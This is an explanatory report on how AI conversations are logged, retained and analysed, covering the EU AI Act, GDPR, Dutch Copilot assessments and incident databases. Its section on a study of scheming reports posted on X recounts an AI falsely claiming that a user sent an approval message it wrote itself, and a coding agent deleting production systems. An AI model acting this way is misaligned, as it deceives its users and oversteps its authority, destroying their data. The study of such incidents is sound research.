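| Sessions of Claude Code and Cowork (an assistant for office tasks) on users' computers | 6 years, unless the organisation sets a different period |
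| Cowork sessions in the cloud | No default period |

The Compliance API solves part of the problem Vanik had when Claude Code deleted his old session files, at least for business customers. But a user who has done something wrong can delete a chat before anyone exports it. The Compliance API also doesn't capture local sessions under zero data retention, so the customers who most need their own copy have to build another way to get one. For organisations under the HIPAA arrangement, it keeps local transcripts for only 30 days. The records Anthropic lists for it don't include prompts that a customer's own software sends to the Claude API.

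Customers of ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, the version for universities, can use OpenAI's compliance interface to copy conversations into their archiving and legal-search tools. The separate audit log for OpenAI's API records administrative actions, such as creating an access key, but not prompts or answers. A security team that searched only this log could see that someone had made a new key on Friday night but not what the key's owner asked the model to do.

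Anthropic is also testing an export in the OpenTelemetry format. Once the records reach the customer's monitoring service, that service's retention and access rules apply. A hospital could therefore negotiate zero data retention with Anthropic but, because of a developer's default setting, still store the same patient details in a monitoring tool that many of its engineers can open.

### The court order that stopped OpenAI deleting chats

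A court can override a provider's promise to delete conversations. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging copyright infringement. The newspaper wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence, because some might reproduce its articles, and argued that OpenAI was destroying them. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve, until further notice, the output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted.

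According to OpenAI's statement that June, the order covered people on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, business customers on the Team plan, and API customers without a zero data retention agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with such an agreement. If a small law firm on the Team plan deleted a client's chat in June, OpenAI would still have kept it, while nothing changed for a large firm on the Enterprise plan. OpenAI said that it stored the data separately and that only a small, audited legal and security team could open it.

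OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, rejected the objection in June. The duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, and the court approved the change in October. OpenAI continued to hold a limited set of data dating from April to September. In a separate dispute, Wang ordered OpenAI in November to give the news organisations 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

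The order shows why a customer might accept weaker abuse monitoring. A lawsuit that did not involve the law firm suspended the deletion of its clients' information, and the firm could do nothing about it. Logs that customers keep themselves carry the same risk, as Redgrave's warning about Copilot's audit records showed, but only from disputes that reach the customer.

### How Clio finds patterns in stored conversations

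Providers can also try to learn from stored conversations without having staff read them. Anthropic described such a system, Clio, in a December 2024 paper by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues. Clio works in five steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and records a few attributes, such as a short summary of what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other identifying details.
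2. The software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups the summaries whose numbers are close together.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group. The software discards any group with too few separate users or conversations.
4. A model arranges the groups into a hierarchy, so that "fix errors in a web page" might sit under "web programming".
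5. Another automatic check removes groups whose descriptions still reveal private information, and staff explore those that remain.

If 4,000 people ask for help with tax forms, an analyst sees one group with a name like "complete tax returns", its size and how it has changed, but not any person's income.

Clio recovered the mix of topics in 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics with 94% accuracy, against 5% for random guessing. Real conversations move between topics more than artificial ones, so accuracy on live traffic could be lower. In the privacy tests, identifying information decreased at each stage and had almost disappeared from the final groups. A model judged what counted as private in those tests, so any private detail it missed would count as a success.

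Clio found a network of accounts producing spam to influence search engines. Checks on single conversations had missed it because no individual conversation broke the rules, but many of the accounts were sending prompts with the same structure. Clio also exposed mistakes in Anthropic's classifiers, which had sometimes flagged people who wanted help with a CV. For this kind of safety work, authorised staff can trace a pattern back to accounts, so not everyone whose conversations Clio analyses has the privacy that its ordinary reports provide.

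*Safeguarding Claude*, C# Corner's summary of Anthropic's safety measures, lists a related method called *hierarchical summarisation*. It condenses many interactions into summaries and summarises those to detect campaigns such as political influence operations. Neither method can analyse text that Anthropic has not kept, and Anthropic said in 2024 that it excluded trusted organisations with zero retention agreements from Clio's safety analysis.

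### Formal privacy guarantees

Clio's protections are sensible but come with no mathematical guarantee. If the summariser leaves in a rare diagnosis and the later checks miss it, the analyst sees it. Tamkin and colleagues also acknowledged that users might regard Clio's analysis as surveillance.

Researchers at Google proposed a stricter design in 2025. Liu, Cohen and colleagues' *Urania* uses *differential privacy*, which limits how much any one record can affect what a system publishes. Let D and D′ be two collections of conversations that differ in a single record. A randomised analysis M satisfies the standard definition if, for every set of possible results S,

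Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for failure. With ε = 1, including one person's conversation can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from that allowance. An outsider who reads the results therefore learns little about whether the conversation was included.

Urania adds random noise when it groups conversations and again when it chooses the keywords that describe each group. A model then writes the group's description from those keywords without seeing the conversations, so the privacy guarantee holds whatever the model writes. In tests, an attempt to work out whether a particular conversation was in the data was less successful against Urania than against a simplified system modelled on Clio. However, the noise and the use of keywords instead of full summaries make Urania's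 descriptions less detailed.

These privacy protections make isolated AI incidents hard to detect. Suppose a provider counts conversations in which an assistant gave a wrong drug dose and protects the count with a common differential privacy method at ε = 1. The noise typically changes the count by one or two. The provider could still see a count of 500 double after a faulty update, but it couldn't reliably tell a count of one from zero, which is the purpose of the method. Clio's minimum group size also hides small counts. A provider that uses either method could notice a fault that affects thousands of hospital letters, but the nurse or the patient would have to notice the first wrong letter, or the hospital would have to find it in its own log.

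## European law: duties to keep logs and limits on monitoring staff

A hospital that signs a zero data retention agreement can still choose whether to keep its own log, but two European Union laws limit that choice. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires organisations to keep logs of AI systems used for certain sensitive purposes and to report serious harm to an authority. The EU has postponed the logging duties to 2027 and 2028. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts what organisations may record about people and how long they may keep those records.

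### The route from a log to an authority

The AI Act's logging duties apply only to *high-risk* systems. Some of these are products, or safety parts of products, that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Others serve purposes that the Act lists, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The Act calls the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name the *provider* (normally the vendor), and the organisation that uses it the *deployer* (the customer).

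| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Vendor | Build the system so that it can record events automatically |
| 19 | Vendor | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Customer | Monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, inform staff, and warn the vendor and the authority of problems |
| 72 | Vendor | Monitor the system after sale |
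| 73 | Vendor | Report serious incidents to the authority and investigate them |

The European Commission's online copy of the law, *Article 12*, requires "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". The logs must help people spot a risk or a substantial change in the system, and must also support the monitoring under Articles 26 and 72. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. For other systems, the level of detail must suit the system's purpose, so it is unclear whether a log must include prompts and answers.

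*Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, requires vendors to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Article 26 limits the customer's duty in the same way, so a customer may have no logs to keep if the tool runs on the vendor's servers. Neither article covers a company that supplies only the underlying model. The required six months is slightly longer than the 180 days for which Microsoft keeps Copilot's audit records by default, so a customer that used Copilot for a high-risk purpose would probably have to extend that period.

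According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the customer must report in two cases. If it has reason to think the system may endanger people even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the vendor or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and stop using the system. Such a risk is close to what the OECD calls a hazard. If there is a serious incident, the customer must immediately inform the vendor, then the importer or distributor and the authority. If it cannot reach the vendor, it takes over the vendor's duty to report.

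Under Article 72, the customer sends its observations to the vendor, as the appliedAI Institute explains in its guidance on the Act. Articles 12, 26 and 73 don't mention user ratings, so whether a thumbs-down counts as an observation depends largely on how the vendor sets up its monitoring.

The Act's definition of a serious incident, which SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces, covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The deadlines in the European Commission's *Article 73* run from the day the company becomes aware of the incident:

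- 15 days for most serious incidents
- 10 days if someone has died
- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which is broadly one that harms people in several EU countries

These are outer limits. The vendor must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. It can send an incomplete report and add the rest later.

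The vendor must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must inform the authority before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, and it must notify the Commission of every serious incident, whether or not it has acted. Korman had no rule against alterations to rely on when Copilot's behaviour changed while he was still collecting evidence.

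### Postponed dates and unfinished guidance

The AI Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the logging duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules for systems with a listed purpose, such as hiring, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

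The start date of the vendor's duty to report incidents is less clear. Articles 12, 19 and 26 are in the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but Articles 72 and 73 are in a later one. The think tank Future of Privacy Forum (2026) notes that the Omnibus left the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 unchanged, except for provisions with their own dates. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, however, describes the amended monitoring rules as having a grace period. The disagreement may have little practical effect, because a vendor has to report only on high-risk systems, and most of the rules for those systems do not apply yet.

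Many existing systems may stay outside the rules even after those dates. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the Act will cover high-risk systems already in service only if their design changes significantly afterwards, and the position of public authorities is unclear. A hiring tool that an employer installed in 2026 and never changed could therefore fall outside the logging duties. If its vendor replaced the underlying model, the Act might apply, depending on whether that counts as a significant change in design.

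Article 73 of the AI Act required the European Commission to publish guidance on serious incidents by 2 August 2025. The Commission released a draft for comment on 26 September, almost eight weeks late (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). A year later the guidance was still a draft, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The Commission has published a separate reporting template for the most capable general-purpose models, which fall under other rules.

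Under the draft, if nobody knows where an incident happened, the vendor should report it in the country where the customer has its business, according to the law firm Freshfields. In sectors that already have equivalent reporting rules, companies report only breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act and everything else under the sector's own law, according to another firm, Latham & Watkins. If an AI medical device injured one patient and systematically underrated the pain of patients from a minority, its maker would report the injury under the rules for medical devices and the discrimination under the AI Act.

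The Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk are also still in draft. Vendors cannot yet be sure whether the rules cover their products or which faults they would have to report.

### Why most office assistants fall outside these duties

A general assistant that drafts emails and summarises meetings is neither a regulated product nor a system for one of the listed purposes. The European Commission (2025) explains that the Act sets no requirements for AI systems outside its regulated categories. When the Commission proposed the law, it estimated that about 85% of all AI systems would fall outside these categories.

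The Dutch government reached a similar view of Microsoft 365 Copilot. SLM Rijk, the office that negotiates with Microsoft, Google and Amazon for Dutch public bodies, began assessing how Copilot might affect people's fundamental rights but stopped because the questions did not suit a tool that people can use for almost anything. *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024) explains that the AI Act did not require this assessment for Copilot, which SLM Rijk classed as a general-purpose system, and that the office wanted to gain experience with the method.

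So if Copilot invents a clause in a contract summary, Article 73 doesn't require Microsoft to report it. The same would apply to the heater shop's wrong returns period and, in most uses, to the confidential emails that Copilot summarised in January 2026. The GDPR separately requires organisations to report breaches of personal data, but a wrong answer is not usually one.

As with the US federal rules, duties under the Act depend on what an organisation uses AI for, and staff can change that in a minute. A recruiter might paste 40 CVs into Copilot and ask for the best five. Under Article 25, an organisation that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose can take on the vendor's duties. The recruiter's employer might not know this had happened. Copilot's audit log would not show her question, so the employer could find out only by asking staff or reading their prompts, and the GDPR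 limits the reading of prompts.

### A hiring tool that rejects too many women

In an invented example of how the duties would work together, a Dutch transport company starts using an AI tool in January 2028 to rank applicants for planner jobs, and its recruiters interview only those the tool shortlists. About 20 women and 30 men with similar qualifications apply each month. The tool marks applicants down for career breaks, which more of the women have taken, and shortlists 30% of the women and 40% of the men.

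In a typical month the shortlist contains six women and 12 men. If the tool treated men and women alike, the shortlist would contain about seven women and 11 men. About one woman a month loses an interview because of the tool. Recruiters are unlikely to notice this, and each rejected applicant knows only about her own rejection.

The company can find the problem by comparing the two shortlisting rates over a longer period. Chance alone produces some difference between them, and its typical size is the standard error:

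standard error = √( p(1 − p) × (1/w + 1/m) )

Here p is the share of all applicants who were shortlisted (36%), w is the number of women and m is the number of men. A gap of about three standard errors is hard to explain by chance.

| Records available | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Gap, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 6 of 20 | 12 of 30 | 0.7 |
| Six months | 36 of 120 | 72 of 180 | 1.8 |
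| 18 months | 108 of 360 | 216 of 540 | 3.1 |
| One month from 40 similar employers | 240 of 800 | 480 of 1,200 | 4.6 |

If the company kept logs for only the legal minimum of six months, it would see a gap that might be due to chance. It needs about a year and a half of records to be reasonably sure that the gap is real. A vendor with 40 such customers could see the problem within a month, but only if it knew which applicants were women, and employers may have good reasons not to share that information.

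Article 26 makes the company responsible for monitoring the tool, but it ties that monitoring to the vendor's instructions for use. If the instructions don't mention comparing men and women, the company may never do it. Suppose that it does, and that it has kept its records for longer than the minimum. The case could then proceed as follows:

1. On 2 July 2029 an analyst in the personnel department reports the gap. The company now has reason to think the tool may threaten applicants' right to equal treatment, so it must stop using it and alert the vendor and the Dutch authority without undue delay.
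2. On 9 July the company's lawyers conclude that the tool has probably broken EU law against sex discrimination. This is a serious incident, and the company must immediately tell the vendor first and then the authority.
3. The vendor must report to the authority as soon as it considers the link reasonably likely, and by 24 July at the latest if it learned of the incident on 9 July.
4. The authority passes the case to the national bodies that protect fundamental rights and takes any measures within seven days of receiving the report.

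The vendor's reporting deadline could be disputed. Article 73 counts from the day the vendor "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. If the company's knowledge counted, and knowing about the gap on 2 July were enough, the vendor would have only until 17 July. Freshfields describes the draft guidance as counting from the vendor's own awareness, which supports the later date.

The tool's log alone cannot prove discrimination. Investigators would need to combine several records:

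| Record | Who probably holds it | What it could prove |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's log, with scores, dates and software versions | Vendor, customer or both | How the tool ranked each applicant |
| Application forms and CVs | Customer | Each applicant's sex, qualifications and career breaks |
| Recruiters' interview lists | Customer | Whether staff followed the ranking |
| Records of changes to the software | Vendor | When the tool began to mark down career breaks |

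The best way to test the cause is to remove the career break from an old application and rescore it with the same version of the tool. If the score rises, the break was lowering it. This works only if the company still has the application and the vendor still has that version, which is a good reason for the rule against altering the system too early. A company that deleted rejected applicants' CVs after a month to protect their privacy would still have their scores but could not run the test.

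Unfair ranking by ethnic origin would be harder to detect than unfair ranking by sex. Application forms often record an applicant's sex, but employers rarely record ethnic origin, and the GDPR gives that information special protection. The Omnibus widens the legal basis for using personal data to detect some kinds of bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The company would still have to obtain data on applicants' ethnic origin.

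Article 26 requires the company to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk AI system to help make decisions about them. Neither Article 26 nor Article 73 requires anyone to tell the rejected women what the investigation found.

### What the GDPR requires of a log

An employee's stored prompts and her ratings of the answers are personal data about her. The prompts are often also personal data about the clients or colleagues she mentions. Replacing her name with a code, which the GDPR calls *pseudonymisation*, does not change this, because someone with the key or enough other information could still identify her.

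The GDPR therefore requires an organisation to have a legal basis for keeping such records, a stated purpose and a time limit. The transport company's legal basis for the hiring tool's logs is straightforward, because the AI Act requires it to keep them. No such requirement covers an ordinary office assistant, so a law firm that logs its solicitors' use of Copilot needs another basis, such as a legitimate interest in security that outweighs the intrusion on its staff. Relying on their consent would be unwise, since employees cannot easily refuse their employer.

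The AI Act's six-month minimum applies unless provided otherwise in EU or national law, "in particular in Union law on the protection of personal data". The Act does not specify when privacy would justify a shorter period, and an employer that deleted its logs early for privacy reasons would be taking a legal risk.

The purpose for which a firm keeps data limits how it can use that data later. If it keeps prompts to investigate leaks, a manager cannot simply search them to find out which solicitors ask basic questions. This limit also helps the firm detect AI incidents, because a solicitor who expects her manager to read her complaints may not admit that she sent a client a faulty summary.

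An organisation must carry out a *data protection impact assessment* (DPIA), a written study of the risks to the people concerned and how to reduce them, before it starts especially risky processing of personal data. *Data protection impact assessment (DPIA) using Microsoft 365 as an example*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, lists surveillance among those risks. Using Microsoft 365 does not automatically require a DPIA, because the risk depends on the modules, licences and settings the customer chooses.

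Many European companies have a works council, a body that employees elect to represent them. In Germany and the Netherlands, an employer generally needs the council's agreement before it introduces a system that monitors staff. Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at work, but does not require their agreement.

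### The Dutch assessments of Copilot

The most detailed public account of how these rules apply to an office assistant comes from the Netherlands. SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutes, commissioned a DPIA of the paid education version of Microsoft 365 Copilot from the consultancy Privacy Company and published it in December 2024. SLM Rijk published its findings for the government the same month. The IT magazine Computable reported that SURF's 213-page assessment described four high risks and seven groups of smaller ones.

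Most of the high risks came from Microsoft's lack of openness about the data it collected. Erasmus Magazine's *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365's AI assistant* (2025) quotes SURF as saying that "It's not clear what personal data Microsoft collects and stores" about the use of Copilot. The government's contract allows Microsoft to process personal data only on its customers' instructions, but according to the news site Privacy-Web, the assessment found that Microsoft was also processing data outside those instructions.

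SURF and SLM Rijk advised their members not to use Copilot for the time being, although SLM Rijk allowed limited pilots to continue. IBD (2025), the information security service for Dutch municipalities, warned them that Copilot stored prompts and answers, and told them to limit unnecessary storage.

Microsoft answered with a letter of commitments, which Belghmidi published on the company's Dutch website in *Microsoft commitments to M365 Copilot DPIA*. Microsoft promised to keep personal data in diagnostic records for no more than 18 months, except for data it needed for security or legal reasons. It also promised a guide to help people read the data they receive when they ask what Microsoft holds about them, and more detail about the kinds of data involved.

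Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (September 2025) reported that two of the four high risks had fallen to medium and the other two to low.

| High risk in December 2024 | What Microsoft did | Rating in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People could not get full access to their own data | Explained why some fields in its replies were empty | Low |
| Customers could not see or control the data Microsoft said it needed to run the service | Published more documentation | Low |
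| Someone might identify people from coded records that Microsoft kept for an unknown time | Set the limit of 18 months | Medium |
| Answers could contain wrong information about people | Promised interface changes to encourage checking | Medium |

The low ratings depend on customers taking precautions, such as blocking Copilot's access to Bing and checking the quality of Copilot's output. SURF dropped its advice against using Copilot and recommended cautious, limited use.

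PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist* describes tests of Copilot. By intercepting network traffic, Privacy Company found that Copilot sent 208 types of *telemetry* event, which are automatic reports about how someone is using the software. In an accuracy test, Copilot suggested five recent scientific papers with different titles but cited the same article in the test files for all five. A reader who checked only that each paper had a source would have missed this.

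Privacy Company also criticised the "Workplace Harms" filter, which is meant to stop Copilot from judging employees based on workplace messages. Microsoft says it developed the filter in dialogue with works councils. But by September 2025 it had published only four sentences about the filter's purpose, and customers could not adjust the filter or turn it off. A filter that protects employees from unfair judgement can also remove information a colleague needs. If it does so without a notice, the reader can't tell that the answer is incomplete.

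SURF asked institutions that used Copilot to send it copies of all complaints about inaccurate personal data, including complaints about wrong filtering. A university might treat one invented accusation against a professor as a freak error, but SURF could compare it with complaints from other universities and raise any pattern with Microsoft, with which it was already negotiating. VA's patient safety staff lacked this kind of reporting, which does not depend on the AI Act. However, it collects only errors that someone has noticed, and each copy of a complaint spreads the false statement a little further.

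*DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026) gives Microsoft's account of the most recent reassessment, in May 2026. According to this account, the advice had not changed and the same two medium risks remained. Microsoft disputes that either risk breaches the GDPR. On accuracy, it argues that users should check Copilot's answers because Copilot supports them and does not make decisions for them. VA's leaders made much the same argument about their chat tools, but it fails whenever users do not recognise an error. Microsoft's account does not mention the complaints that SURF asked for.

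Microsoft argues that it needs to retain diagnostic data to keep its services secure, up to date and working, and that this data does not include customers' content. SURF's assessment found the 18-month retention period longer than necessary, noting that the amount and detail of the telemetry make it easier to identify people. A customer can shorten the period only by deleting the user's account or leaving Microsoft 365.

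### Long or short retention

The main reason to keep records for a long time is that some faults are discovered late. In the invented example, six months of logs would not have been enough to distinguish discrimination from chance. The gap in Copilot's audit log may have lasted about a year, and without the lost logs, Vanik was unsure what normal behaviour had looked like.

Supporters of short retention can point to two measures that would help the transport company investigate faults discovered late without keeping everything. It could delete the applications but store monthly totals, such as six of 20 women and 12 of 30 men. The totals would show that a gap existed, but without the applications the company could not show that career breaks caused it. The company could also freeze the relevant records as soon as someone suspects a fault, but only those it has not already deleted.

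One argument for short retention is that it protects the people whose data is in the records. Each extra month of storage adds to the risks that lead customers to seek zero data retention, and a court order like the one against OpenAI can block later deletion. Long retention can even make incidents harder to find if employees who feel watched move their work to personal accounts or stop reporting mistakes.

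Supporters of long retention reply that an organisation can reduce these dangers without deleting anything, by replacing names with codes, letting only a few investigators read the records and logging each time they do. The Dutch assessments suggest that these measures don't fully solve the problem, because SURF still saw a medium risk in coded records that Microsoft kept for 18 months.

These arguments are stronger for some records than for others, so a single retention period for everything is a poor compromise. The company has good reason to keep the hiring tool's applications, scores and software versions until the time for discrimination claims has passed, and to let very few people read them. An office assistant makes fewer decisions about people, and its prompts reveal far more about the staff who type them. An employer could delete the text of conversations after a month or two, keep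 the audit log for longer, and keep any conversation that someone has complained about until the complaint is resolved. But this could destroy useful evidence. The heater shop, for example, might have deleted its wrong answer about returns before the buyer complained on day 60.

Under Microsoft's default settings, customers cannot search the record that lasts longest. Audit entries from the start of the confidential-email fault expired in July 2026, but Microsoft's policy lets it keep diagnostic data from the same day until July 2027. Microsoft has not said whether the diagnostic data could show which customers the fault affected.

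## Incident databases and published transcripts: what outsiders can detect

Nobody outside Microsoft can search its diagnostic data. Researchers, regulators and other customers learn of a fault only if someone makes it public, for example in a news story, a court filing or a screenshot. Two public databases collect such reports of AI incidents. Human editors build the AI Incident Database, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to sort the news.

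### How editors and language models build the records

People submit sources, such as newspaper articles or regulators' notices, to the AI Incident Database through a web form. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) contains the instructions for its editors. For an event to count as an incident, the source must describe a specific event, an identifiable AI system that helped cause it, and harm or near harm, with adequate evidence. Editors test the AI's role by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it.

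Database editors group ten articles about one crash, and a lawsuit that a victim files a year later, into a single incident. If the same system causes similar harm again for similar reasons, they can record a "variant" of the first incident. They do not decide whether an allegation is true, but they prefer public documents such as court filings, then independent reporting, and they accept a first-hand social media post if it is the only direct evidence.

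The OECD's monitor uses only news, and OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process:

1. Event Registry, a news-monitoring service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 groups a day concern AI.
2. A small language model discards groups that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events.
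3. The models also label each article separately, and the most common label decides how the monitor classifies the event.
4. Another model writes a title, a summary and a list of harms from three of the articles.
5. The software finds the ten existing entries most similar to the new one, and a model decides whether any of them describes the same event.

The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate entries. The monitor could therefore count a lawsuit over an incident as a second incident, whereas the AI Incident Database would add it to the first. The OECD does not verify the articles.

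The databases also differ in how they treat near misses. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a bank employee who stops a customer from sending money to a scammer with a cloned voice. The AI Incident Database can record this as an incident, but under the OECD's definitions it would be a hazard. If a nurse noticed a missing instruction in a draft letter, the AI Incident Database would probably not record it, because its editors normally exclude errors that stay in private drafts.

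Neither database gives a clear current total. The AI Incident Database held more than 750 incidents and 3,000 reports in 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). Its incident numbers have since reached at least 1,218, although editors have retired some after merging duplicates. The OECD's methodology page gives about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another, or roughly 3,700 or 11,000 a year.

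### The two Copilot faults in the databases

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* covers the files missing from Copilot's audit log in 2025. Its only source is Korman's account on his employer's blog. The entry dates the incident to 4 July 2025, the day he found the fault, although the fault may have begun a year earlier. It lists Microsoft as developer and deployer, and identifies the harmed parties only as Copilot's business customers and organisations that rely on audit logs. It does not estimate how many customers had incomplete logs or for how long.

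Atherton and McGregor normally exclude security demonstrations that have led to no known harm. The editors may have counted the incomplete logs themselves as harm, which would be reasonable if a hospital needed those logs to meet a legal duty.

OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* covers the same fault with six articles from 20 and 21 August 2025. Two of them have the same headline on different sites, so they are not six independent reports. The model classified the fault as an incident, although its explanation says that "no specific harm event is described" and the OECD's own definitions would make it a hazard. The explanations for some of the articles also refer to unauthorised access, but Korman had reported missing log entries, not a way around access rights.

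The OECD entry on the confidential emails has a similar problem. It describes the fault as "unauthorized access to private emails" and a violation of privacy rights, but Microsoft said Copilot had shown the messages only to people who could already read them. The summary omits which mail folders were affected, when the fault began and how many organisations it reached. The AI Incident Database does not appear to have an entry for this fault.

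Either entry could alert a customer that had missed the news, but neither would help it find out whether the fault had affected its own staff.

### What press coverage leaves out

Both Copilot faults reached the databases because someone outside Microsoft published them. If Korman had worked for a customer that had promised Microsoft confidentiality, the audit-log fault might have remained private.

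Neither database includes faults that only a customer and its vendor know about. Journalists also tend to choose incidents that are new, emotive or severe, so a death after a long chatbot conversation is far more likely to become an entry than a wrong figure in a contract summary. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD study of the monitor's data, therefore tracks changes in media attention to themes such as child safety and cyberattacks. That attention could rise because there are more incidents or because there is more interest in them.

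Atherton and McGregor also tell editors to exclude degraded performance unless it has meaningful consequences, so the Claude faults of August 2025 would normally not qualify. This rule keeps the database from filling up with complaints, but it also prevents customers from using the database to check whether other companies have noticed the same decline.

### Transcripts that users posted on X

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London looked for incidents that the press had missed. They searched X (formerly Twitter) rather than news articles, looking for screenshots of AI conversations and links to shared chats. The UK's AI Security Institute funded the study.

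They were interested in *scheming*, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what the system's developers or users intend. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which can be secretive or against the user's wishes without being both, so an assistant that openly ignored an order to stop could count.

| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI alongside a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat | 3,391,950 |
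| Posts left after a small language model removed those that seemed unrelated | 183,420 |
| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at 5 or more out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents, after merging posts about the same event | 698 |

Most of the 698 incidents only just qualified. Claude gave 516 of them a score of 5, which allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or doubts about credibility. One incident scored 8 and none scored 9.

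In one post, Claude had written itself a message approving the release of a website, released the site, and then claimed that the user had sent the message. In another, a coding agent deleted a company's production systems, along with 2.5 years of student submissions. The researchers judged most of the harms limited or easy to reverse. They cautioned that in the worst cases, the AI system might have been misunderstanding its instructions rather than scheming.

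The monthly count rose from 65 incidents in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase, while posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold. General chatter about scheming is therefore a less likely explanation for the rise. But the researchers accept that the rise could reflect wider use of AI agents or a greater readiness to post good evidence. They do not know how many conversations took place, so they cannot calculate how often the behaviour occurs.

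### How reliable the count is

To check the scoring, two researchers and nine language models rated the same 52 posts. The two researchers' agreement with each other was 0.70 on a version of Cohen's kappa that gives more weight to large disagreements. Among the models, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed most closely with the researchers' combined scores, at 0.77.

That is a good result, but it is weak evidence about false alarms. The researchers chose the 52 posts to include examples of every behaviour they had identified. Among the filtered posts, only about one in 200 scored 5 or more. If Claude wrongly passed 0.2% of the irrelevant posts, it would add about 365 false reports, or two fifths of the 895. A test on 52 posts cannot rule out an error rate that low. Claude was also scoring complaints about Claude. It would have been a stronger test to have people check a sample after the scoring.

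Some of the evidence may not be genuine. The researchers regard links to shared chats as reliable because users cannot alter them, but anyone can fake a screenshot. They told Claude to give lower ratings to jokes, promotions and implausible claims, and they looked into the background of only some incidents.

Their approach to privacy was also incomplete. They removed usernames before reviewing the posts and used models that did not keep the text for training. But their paper includes identifiers and links for its example posts, so readers can find the people who wrote them. This could also expose clients or colleagues named in screenshots, who, unlike the posters, had not chosen to share anything publicly.

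The researchers found that the AI Incident Database had captured only a small fraction of the incidents they had collected. This is partly because the database relies on the press, and partly because many of the posted incidents caused no harm that its editors would count. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) is a single entry covering the whole study of nearly 700 cases.

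### Applying the method to enterprise systems

A search of public posts would probably find few incidents in enterprise systems, because a screenshot from work usually contains something confidential, such as a patient's record or a client's contract. Shaffer Shane and colleagues recognise that professional developers may be unable to share transcripts for this reason. They also warn that X over-represents technology workers and probably under-represents uses in healthcare and government.

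Users are also unlikely to post about many workplace faults. The search looked for words that suggested deception or shock, but the employee who sent a buyer the wrong returns period noticed nothing unusual and so had no reason to post. A missing audit entry does not appear on a user's screen. Copilot's summaries of confidential emails did, but posting one would have disclosed the email's contents publicly.

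Public posts are more useful when consumers and businesses use the same faulty model. A company that noticed the complaints about Claude on Reddit and X in August 2025 could have taken its own staff's reports more seriously.

A company could get more from the method by applying it to its own conversation logs. A model that is cheap to run could discard ordinary conversations, a stronger one could score the rest, and a person could read those with the highest scores. Unlike the researchers, the company would know how many conversations had taken place, so it could calculate a rate and compare it from month to month. This would work even under zero data retention, as long as the company kept its own logs.

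The company would need to estimate false alarms on a random sample before trusting the results. It would also be running software that reads everything its staff type, so in the EU the GDPR's limits on monitoring staff would apply.

### Proposals for reporting flaws

People who cannot publish a transcript could still report the fault privately if someone would receive the report. Korman could report a gap in an audit log to Microsoft's security team because it is a recognisable security flaw. Many AI faults are not, and a participant in the NIST workshops did not know where to report them.

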